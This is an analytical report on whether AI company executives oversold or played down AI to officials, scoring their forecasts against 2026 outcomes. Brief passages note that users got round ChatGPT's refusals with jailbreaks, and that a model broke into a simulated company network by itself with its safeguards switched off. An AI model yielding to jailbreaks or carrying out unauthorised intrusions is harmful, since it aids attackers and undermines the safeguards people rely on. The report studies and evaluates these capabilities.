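One expert thought the industry influenced officials most by appearing unanimous, an impression that trade associations can help create. An official who mistakes one lobbying position for several independent judgements makes the error described above about repeated warnings.

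The study is good evidence that companies try to shape what officials think, and of how they do it, but it does not measure whether they succeed. Its counts record how often experts considered a channel important, and the experts were neither a random sample nor neutral about the industry. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about its influence. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* is less cautious. It describes how large AI companies "control the narrative" and draws remedies from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies.

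Agenda-setting is hard to assess with the four-link test because it can influence officials without giving them false beliefs. One expert complained that companies kept attention on generated text and images while police and military uses of AI were ignored. An official influenced in this way might be right about everything they had considered and still be alarmed about the wrong things.

### When policy matches what a company wanted

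Critics often argue backwards from policy: the government did what the company wanted, so the company must have got to the officials. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has spent years warning against this inference. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, write that the fact that a rule serves an industry well is "deeply insufficient" to show capture. They ask critics for three things:

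- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

They set this bar because an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of something that helps everyone. For example, a rule that made AI models harder to steal would benefit both a developer and the public. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, add that a match may also reflect ordinary representation, in which officials listen to an industry as they would to any other group. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the study of public comments, repeats this caution for AI rules.

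A document that looks damning may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view and to protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it only shows what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, an AI lobbyist's email boasting of winning over a minister would be good evidence of what the company intended, but a critic would still need evidence from the minister's side.

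This standard may be so strict that hardly any charge could meet it, especially when companies and governments keep records of their meetings private. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but think people currently see capture far too often. They have doubts even about the American case they consider closest to full proof, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the market.

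Capture also differs from deception. An official can know all the facts and still favour a company in the hope of a job there, or can believe a company's exaggerations and regulate it harshly as a result. Both come in degrees. Carpenter wrote in an essay republished by ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong, and that there are no agreed measures of it. There is no agreed measure of how far a company has misled someone either. In the invented example, an official who went to 45% after a warning that justified 39% would be slightly too alarmed and might well choose the same policy, while one who went to 79% might choose a very different policy.

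## Did executives oversell near-term AI to officials?

Executives gave officials bold forecasts about AI, and the president of the European Commission apparently repeated one in a speech. Policies that would have been different without those forecasts are much harder to find. In at least one case, officials reportedly checked an executive's claim and decided it was a sales pitch.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

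Von der Leyen's forecast on 20 May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the next year was a small part of her argument for a more flexible EU budget. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that officials had committed 90% of the current budget from the start, in what she called a different world, and had left less than 4% for flexible use. AI was her first example of why this was a problem, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. Right after her forecast, she said that nobody could know yet where innovation would have taken Europe by the end of the next budget.

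The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and waited about three months for an answer. The Commission then supplied sources and quotations, as Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025). The scientists who later wrote to von der Leyen named Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources. But L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian article that links to the Commission's reply, also lists Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the article, the Commission also cited the scientific literature and professional knowledge within its own departments.

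Bengio's inclusion matters because he does not run an AI company. If he agreed with the executives about 2026, the Commission had at least one opinion from outside the industry, though not a neutral one, since he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. If he had said only that human-level AI might arrive within a wide range of years, von der Leyen was relying on three executives for the date.

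The list may not show where she got the forecast. The council found that at least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, RTÉ reported. Someone at the Commission may therefore have looked for sources after the request arrived. In that case, the reply shows how staff defended the forecast, and the speechwriter could have found it anywhere.

The scientists published their letter on 10 November 2025 with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and it had more than 200 four days later. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. They argued that repeating such claims made it harder for Commission staff to assess what AI companies told them, just as the Commission was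 starting to regulate those companies. That is a serious charge, but the number of signatories shows only that many academics disagreed with her.

Her wording is partly defensible because she said "approach", which is weaker than "reach", although MLex summarised her as saying that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the next year. The Commission denied that it was predicting human-level AI for the next year, which fits her weaker wording. Its spokesperson also told RTÉ that planning must stay flexible and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That fairly describes her budget argument, but she had given the conference only one scenario for AI.

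No one seems to have traced a law or budget line to the forecast. When the Commission proposed its next long-term budget in July 2025, it cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and left some of the money unallocated. Euronews (2025) reported that von der Leyen justified the extra flexibility by recalling how hard it had been to react to past crises. Europe had just been through a pandemic, a war and an energy shock, so she had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to want that flexibility.

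The Commission's AI plans are a better place to look for the forecast's effect on spending. Shrishak and Birhane point out that its AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". But the Commission published that plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, and a government would also build data centres if it only wanted to rent less computing power from American companies. A later Commission strategy, Apply AI, aims to mobilise around €1 billion to get more organisations using AI. Its healthcare section covers more accurate clinical decisions and less paperwork, neither of which requires human-level reasoning. Even Shrishak and Birhane, who are among the forecast's harshest critics, do not identify any spending that the Commission would have avoided if it had expected AGI in 2040.

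Von der Leyen was not the only official to make such a claim. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence for the first time, and he too gave no evidence. He endorsed Huang in the same speech.

### What Altman told officials in private

Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman spoke with him by phone for 25 minutes. According to The Japan Times, three people familiar with the call said Altman told Trump the industry would achieve AGI during his administration. Altman also presented a $100 billion data-centre deal between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as the way to reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

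Altman made the same prediction to the Senate four months later, so he was willing to say it in public as well as in private. But it was a convenient forecast to give Trump, because it placed the achievement within his presidency. It was also as loosely defined as the Senate testimony, so Trump could not know what would count as a miss.

The call worked as a pitch. The Information reported that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank joined Altman and Trump to launch Stargate the day after the inauguration. It is less clear whether the forecast contributed much. Altman was offering a new president an enormous private investment to announce in his first week, and Trump had good reason to accept even if he had no opinion about AGI. The Japan Times describes Altman as appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal.

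On 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US government officials on 30 January. The reporters connected it with talk of an imminent breakthrough in "Ph.D.-level super-agents", which might, for example, design, test and deliver new payment software from a single request. Their sources in government and at the leading companies said recent progress had exceeded projections. The reporters also warned that investors had reason to hype small advances, and that AI's tendency to make things up would be an even bigger problem in software that acted by itself.

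The briefing was less secretive than this suggests, since OpenAI had announced it publicly when it released a policy blueprint that month, according to The Decoder. *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025), published in the partisan magazine The New American, relayed a later Axios report that Altman gave government leaders and policy experts an off-the-record demonstration of agent software that OpenAI planned to release by the end of March. A demonstration can mislead, as Google's Gemini video did, but these officials could compare what they saw with the finished product within weeks, while Trump would have to wait until 2029 to check what Altman had told him.

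The most serious allegation about Altman's private claims concerns meetings he held with US intelligence officials in 2017. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New Yorker investigation into those meetings. Altman reportedly told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof, but never provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them later said it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

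If the account is right, Altman tried to alarm officials with a claim he could not support, but he did not mislead them, because they did not believe him. They had an advantage over the European Commission and most senators because intelligence agencies are responsible for finding out what China is doing. However, the account relies on memories of meetings nine years earlier, and officials may have been less sceptical than they remember. Altman may also have believed a rumour. In July 2017 China did publish a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it was a public industrial strategy, not a secret AGI programme.

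According to Kanchwala, The New Yorker also reported that Altman changed his emphasis to suit his audience. He stressed national competition when talking to government officials, and danger and international coordination when talking to people worried about safety. Most lobbyists do something similar, but an official who heard only about competition was missing arguments that Altman used elsewhere.

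### The race with China

The idea of an AGI Manhattan Project had returned by 2024, this time as a proposal for an American one. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund such a programme to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wider public in a June 2024 manifesto.

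An official body had already endorsed the race two months before Altman mentioned Chinese competitors to Trump, so he was not introducing a new idea. This makes it harder to credit or blame any one executive for officials' belief in the race, though the idea had spread among people working in or close to the industry.

The belief combines two claims, that China is good at AI and that its government is trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was strong evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". It argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term development goals first, and that Silicon Valley is the one pursuing superintelligence. This may be right about the government, but DeepSeek has long described AGI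 as its goal, and the Chinese state could decide to back it.

A 20% chance that a rival will build something decisive would justify spending some money on precautions, even if officials are not certain about China's intentions. But an American crash programme might well lead Chinese officials to start their own, creating a race even if there had not been one before. That is a reason to ask for better evidence that a Chinese programme exists than an executive's word or an advisory commission's recommendation, which only shows what the commission's members believed.

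The claim that AI is a race with China is also very useful to companies, because they can answer almost any objection by arguing for moving faster. If a senator worries that a model is unsafe, a company can reply that a Chinese model would be worse. Outsiders find this hard to dispute because much of the relevant evidence is secret.

### What senators made of the testimony

If executives oversold AI to Congress, senators should have sounded more certain after hearing them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for something like this in about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with Altman's first appearance. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits,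 its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in the national interest.

Senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats, according to the paper. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, Blumenthal, the chairman, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". If senators regularly did this, even a careful executive who didn't exaggerate could leave officials with an inflated view of AI.

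But the evidence that they did is thin. Leach's other main example is Dick Durbin, who spoke of AI's "positive potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it, which keeps most of the caution. Both examples concern AI's benefits, and neither includes a date. Leach does quote Blumenthal as thinking that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but he can't have got that from Altman's public testimony, which was vague about timing. Blumenthal was speaking at a hearing where the witnesses were Amodei and two academics, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

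The most extravagant figure Leach quotes also came from Russell, who estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire US stock market. Russell did not explain at the hearing how he arrived at the estimate. Leach cites it to show how widely witnesses shared the industry's optimism. It also shows that senators heard very large claims about AI from a professor who had called for a pause in its development.

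Leach notes that William Dally of Nvidia told senators the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so any influence between them seems to have run from Booker to Dally. Booker may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or he may just have used a familiar cliché.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many witnesses came from industry. Its text says ten of sixteen, but it also says that 21 people testified, which matches its appendix. The appendix labels eight of them (38%) only as technology industry. Adding three people with mixed labels, such as Marcus, makes eleven, and adding two former employees or board members of AI companies makes thirteen (62%). None of these totals quite justifies Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the industry.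 Even the eight include the heads of three small companies that work on synthetic voices or deepfake detection and were not selling AGI.

Leach was the only person who sorted passages from the hearings into themes. Leach also chose which passages to quote and does not report how many fitted each theme, so another researcher might read the same hearings differently. The paper is also hostile to the technology from the outset, describing AI models as machines that copy and do not learn. It is most useful for its suggestive examples, and it does not test whether the hearings changed any senator's mind.

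### Officials who say they judged for themselves

Some officials deny that companies talked them into expecting powerful AI. The best known is Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extremely capable AI within a few years, and that his view did not come from company hype. Buchanan is a more credible witness on this than most politicians would be, because he had studied AI and national security as an academic before he joined the White House and had no commercial interest in selling AI models.

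The government had some evidence of its own by then. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Anyone could also see that AI systems were quickly getting better at published tests of mathematics, science and programming. An official who followed those results might have expected rapid progress even without talking to an executive.

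But Buchanan's account doesn't establish where his belief came from, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them and he was also defending his own record in office. The government's evidence wasn't fully independent either, because companies chose to hand over the models that the institutes tested. Those tests also measured only what the models could do at the time. To forecast from the results, officials had to guess whether progress would continue, and the people who knew most about the next models worked for the companies.

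Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said as he left office that the next few years would determine whether AI's advances ended in "catastrophe", Axios reported. He had access to the country's most sensitive intelligence and may have based his warning on secret evidence, but he could also have been repeating what executives told him, and listeners have no way to tell.

By September 2026, officials were better able to check some of these claims. Altman told Axios (2026) that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". The Trump administration was then reviewing Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, so it could test his claims about Astra but not yet those about later models.

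## Did the forecasts that executives gave officials come true?

By December 2026, some of the dates executives had given officials had passed, and others were close. Most of the forecasts specific enough to check came from Anthropic. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) warned senators about biological attacks. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House when to expect "powerful AI", and gave a firmer date in a public summary. Two months later, Amodei said in an interview that AI could destroy many office jobs, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented the interview as a warning to the US government. Altman told Trump and the Senate to expect AGI within Trump's term, and Fortune (2025) quoted him saying the same in an interview.

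Officials made forecasts too. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Blumenthal repeated the biological warning at the hearing where Amodei gave it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how quickly AI was getting better at hacking, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In the table, "early" means that the forecast date was too early, and "too late" means that the event happened before that date. In several forecasts, the speaker said only that something "could" happen, which is almost impossible to prove wrong. These are scored as if the speaker expected the event by the deadline, because a busy official would probably have heard them that way.

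| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to the Senate, July 2023 | "substantial risk" in "2-3 years" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for biological attacks, without guardrails | July 2026 | Unresolved |
| Blumenthal, in The Washington Times, July 2023 | "two years before we see some of the biological most-severe dangers", and perhaps less | July 2025 | Early |
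| Altman, in Fortune, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Unresolved |
| Anthropic, to the White House, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Unresolved |
| Anthropic, public summary, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Unresolved, but close |
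| Anthropic, to the White House, March 2025 | "dramatic capability advancements" in "the next 2-4 years", particularly in biological weapons and hacking | March 2029 | Right on hacking, unresolved on biology |
| Altman, to the Senate, May 2025 | A wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 (paraphrased) | End of 2026 | Right in mathematics |
| Amodei, to Axios, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10-20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Early at one year, otherwise unresolved |
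| AISI, in Help Net Security, November 2025 | The length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles every eight months (paraphrased) | None | Too late |

### Has "powerful AI" arrived?

Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science and mathematics. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a person with AI's results from 2026 would have had a strong claim to the field's highest honours. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, The Decoder reported. By late November, there was also computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, both cited in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). These results are weak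 evidence about biology, where progress also depends on laboratory work.

Anthropic also expected powerful AI to work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. The best evidence that it can is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

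AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result is better evidence of the model's persistence and ingenuity than of what a criminal could do to a real company with the public version. A second set of tests, on real software and hardware, found clearer limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those it rates as elite.

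Models also became much better at unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The same generation of models still fails at things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. The results are still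 relevant to Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would be able to use any interface available to a person working at a computer, because 73% of the wrong answers across all the models tested involved visual perception.

Anthropic's definition also included controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections, and people outside the companies cannot easily judge whether AI can do this. Powerful AI as Anthropic defined it had probably not arrived by early December 2026. The forecast could still prove right, or it could be a year or so too early. Either outcome would be closer than many researchers would have guessed in early 2025, when most of those surveyed doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough.

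Altman's forecast of AGI within Trump's term is harder to score, because he has never committed to a strict definition. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" in the interview where he made the forecast, TIME reported. By the loose definition he gave the Senate, OpenAI could argue that it already has AGI, and a critic could cite the mugs to argue that it doesn't.

### Forecasts that were too slow

AISI measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete by itself. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 2.8 times longer after a year, while doubling every 4.7 months makes them nearly six times longer.

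AISI was surprised again in the autumn. In April 2026 it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break all the way into an earlier, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. About seven months later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. After the results, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

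AISI had no product to sell and could test some models before release, yet it still underestimated AI. An official who dismissed Anthropic's 2025 warning about hacking as a sales pitch would have been less prepared than one who believed it.

Sceptics are harder to prove wrong because they have rarely given dates. LeCun's comparison with a cat has no deadline, and it is too early to judge Marcus's suggestion that AGI might be 50 years away. The older consensus that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away looks worse. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told senators that many leading researchers had revised those estimates.

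### Did AI make biological attacks easier?

Amodei told senators that AI in 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, "but incompletely and unreliably". He forecast a substantial risk that later models would fill in all of the difficult steps if nobody put guardrails in place. He did not predict a biological attack, so the lack of one would not prove him wrong.

Blumenthal's version was less careful. He said that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years and that it might be shorter. He did not mention guardrails in the quoted remark, which made a conditional risk sound closer to a certainty. He was summarising more than one witness, so he may not have taken the two-year figure from Amodei.

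*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of either version, a trial that ran from June to August 2025, two years after the hearing. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, which is close to the condition in Amodei's forecast.

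Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people with AI got further through the steps and were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

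So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It also involved only novices. Amodei was worried about specialised knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, which AI might supply more usefully to someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory. The trial is reasonable evidence that two years was too early for novices, but it cannot show what the models of July 2026 could do.

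Anthropic's own decisions point towards more danger. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. Hong and colleagues gave their participants unfiltered models from that same series. Their result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide before the trial began. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. These are a developer's cautious judgements about its own products, and outsiders would need a trial of newer models to know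 how much practical help those models give.

### What happened to office jobs?

The one-to-five-year period in Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, but the first year has passed without anything like the disruption he described. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, less than half the lowest rate he forecast. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect it to do so within a year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

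There are signs of trouble for young workers, the group Amodei was most worried about. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

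The 19% figure compares two groups of young workers, and part of the gap could come from growth in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that AI had eliminated 19% of entry-level jobs. Something other than AI, such as rising interest rates, may also explain part of the decline. Other studies in the United States and Britain find similar effects on young people's hiring beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, but ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and few employers could have reorganised around it so quickly.

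French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring for office occupations at 28%. But fewer people were also leaving or losing their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The Canadian evidence is weaker still. Statistics Canada reported in November 2026 that there was no broad evidence of AI substantially reducing hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

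Amodei's message changed while these figures came in. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might become far more productive at the remaining 10%. By June he was again warning of significant, lasting job losses. Officials could have formed quite different ideas of what Anthropic expected, depending on which statement they heard.

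### Why capability ran ahead of its effects

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have held up better than forecasts of its effects on society. One reason is that companies adopt AI faster than they reorganise around it. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*, surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in the year. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and only 31% of those firms had seen a productivity gain. Altman had told senators that AI agents would help run businesses in 2025. Some businesses did use agents, but the forecast was early for the typical French firm.

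Unreliability also slows adoption. Suppose an office task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the whole task correctly only 54% of the time, so an employer still needs someone to check the work. McCrory gives a related explanation for the lack of job losses: there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task.

Hacking differs from work like accounting because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A model that fails one time in seven would do accounting poorly but would still be dangerous when used for hacking. Officials therefore had more reason to act quickly on forecasts about hacking than on forecasts about employment, even when the same company made both.

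The effects on jobs may also come later than forecast. The French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

### Were the forecasts justified when executives made them?

Amodei explained the reasoning behind his 2023 forecast to senators. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these trends imply that the effective computing power used to train a model would grow 5.7- to 20-fold a year, or 32- to 8,000-fold over the two to three years in his forecast. That was a good reason to expect much better models. But his date was closer to a guess, because he did not explain how much improvement it would take to fill in all the missing steps in biology.

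He also relied on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, but he offered its details to senators only in private, so the public could not check it. People outside the companies later overestimated AI's help too. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came in, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. If they could overestimate AI's help by that much in 2025, Amodei's warning in 2023 was not unreasonable.

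Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI had similar support from the trend in model performance, and the results of 2026 have mostly favoured it. Altman's date for AGI had less support. In the interview where he said AGI would probably come during Trump's term, he admitted that his earlier date, 2025, was "totally random", according to NDTV. He may have had better reasons for the newer forecast, since by 2025 he could see OpenAI's unreleased models, but he didn't give officials enough of those reasons to judge it.

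Amodei's jobs forecast was the weakest at the time he made it. Anthropic's own research at the time found that people mainly used AI to help with their work rather than to replace it. Amodei expected that to change within a couple of years, but that would require businesses to reorganise as fast as the models improved. Axios reported then that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it", so even if the warning was exaggerated, it may have misled few of them.

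## Did developers play down risks to avoid regulation?

Critics also accuse developers of playing down AI's dangers to avoid regulation, usually citing the companies' opposition to safety laws. But opposing a law does not by itself make officials less worried. A company can tell a governor that AI may soon help terrorists make weapons and still argue that a particular bill would do little about it. A company reduces officials' alarm only if it tells them a danger is small or withholds evidence that it is large. Few internal documents show whether companies believed what they told officials.

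### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as "high risk", such as software for screening job applicants. In 2022 OpenAI feared that the final law would put all its general-purpose models in that class by default. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to get the European Commission's records of how the company responded.

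Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. They said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, according to a Commission source, but they did not suggest what good rules would look like. OpenAI made its suggestions that September in a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, but it accepted that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways.

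In the Act, "high risk" is a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for, so this was not necessarily a claim that OpenAI's product was safe. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use, and OpenAI was taking much the same position. This suited OpenAI, which builds models and leaves many of the uses to others. But the argument was about who should be responsible for harm, and OpenAI could have made it while expecting a great deal of harm.

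OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave the makers of powerful models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Larger companies were also lobbying for lighter duties, so OpenAI may not have caused the change.

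OpenAI came closest to understating a danger on 31 March 2023, when it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI told them that its instructions to the AI could make it refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that this did not always work, because users could get round the refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. OpenAI had disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 earlier that month that jailbreaks still existed, but an official who relied on the demonstration alone would have thought the safeguards stronger than they were.

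OpenAI's public message in those months was much more alarming than its lobbying. In May Altman asked senators for a licensing agency and then signed the extinction statement, as Fortune (2023) reported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safeguards, then refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. He was right that OpenAI was inconsistent about rules, but officials in Brussels who read the news knew that its chief executive thought AI might be extremely dangerous.

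### What staff said officials were missing

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had themselves acknowledged the risks, but complained that the companies did not have to give governments the details.

Within two weeks of the letter, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted it at the start of its analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The committee also recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which legislators added to the bill. Existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

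LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reports an allegation by one signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval, breaking OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, which did not answer the allegation. If Kokotajlo is right, officials learned of the breach about two years late, and from a former employee. But he did not say that the model had hurt anyone or failed a safety test, so the incident does not show that OpenAI hid a large risk.

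OpenAI staff had a financial reason to keep quiet about any worse cases. LAist cites a Vox report that people leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticise the company, or they would lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI later dropped those terms.

### What developers told California

Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to test whether the model could help someone cause mass casualties or highly damaging cyberattacks. The original version would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue a developer before any harm had happened.

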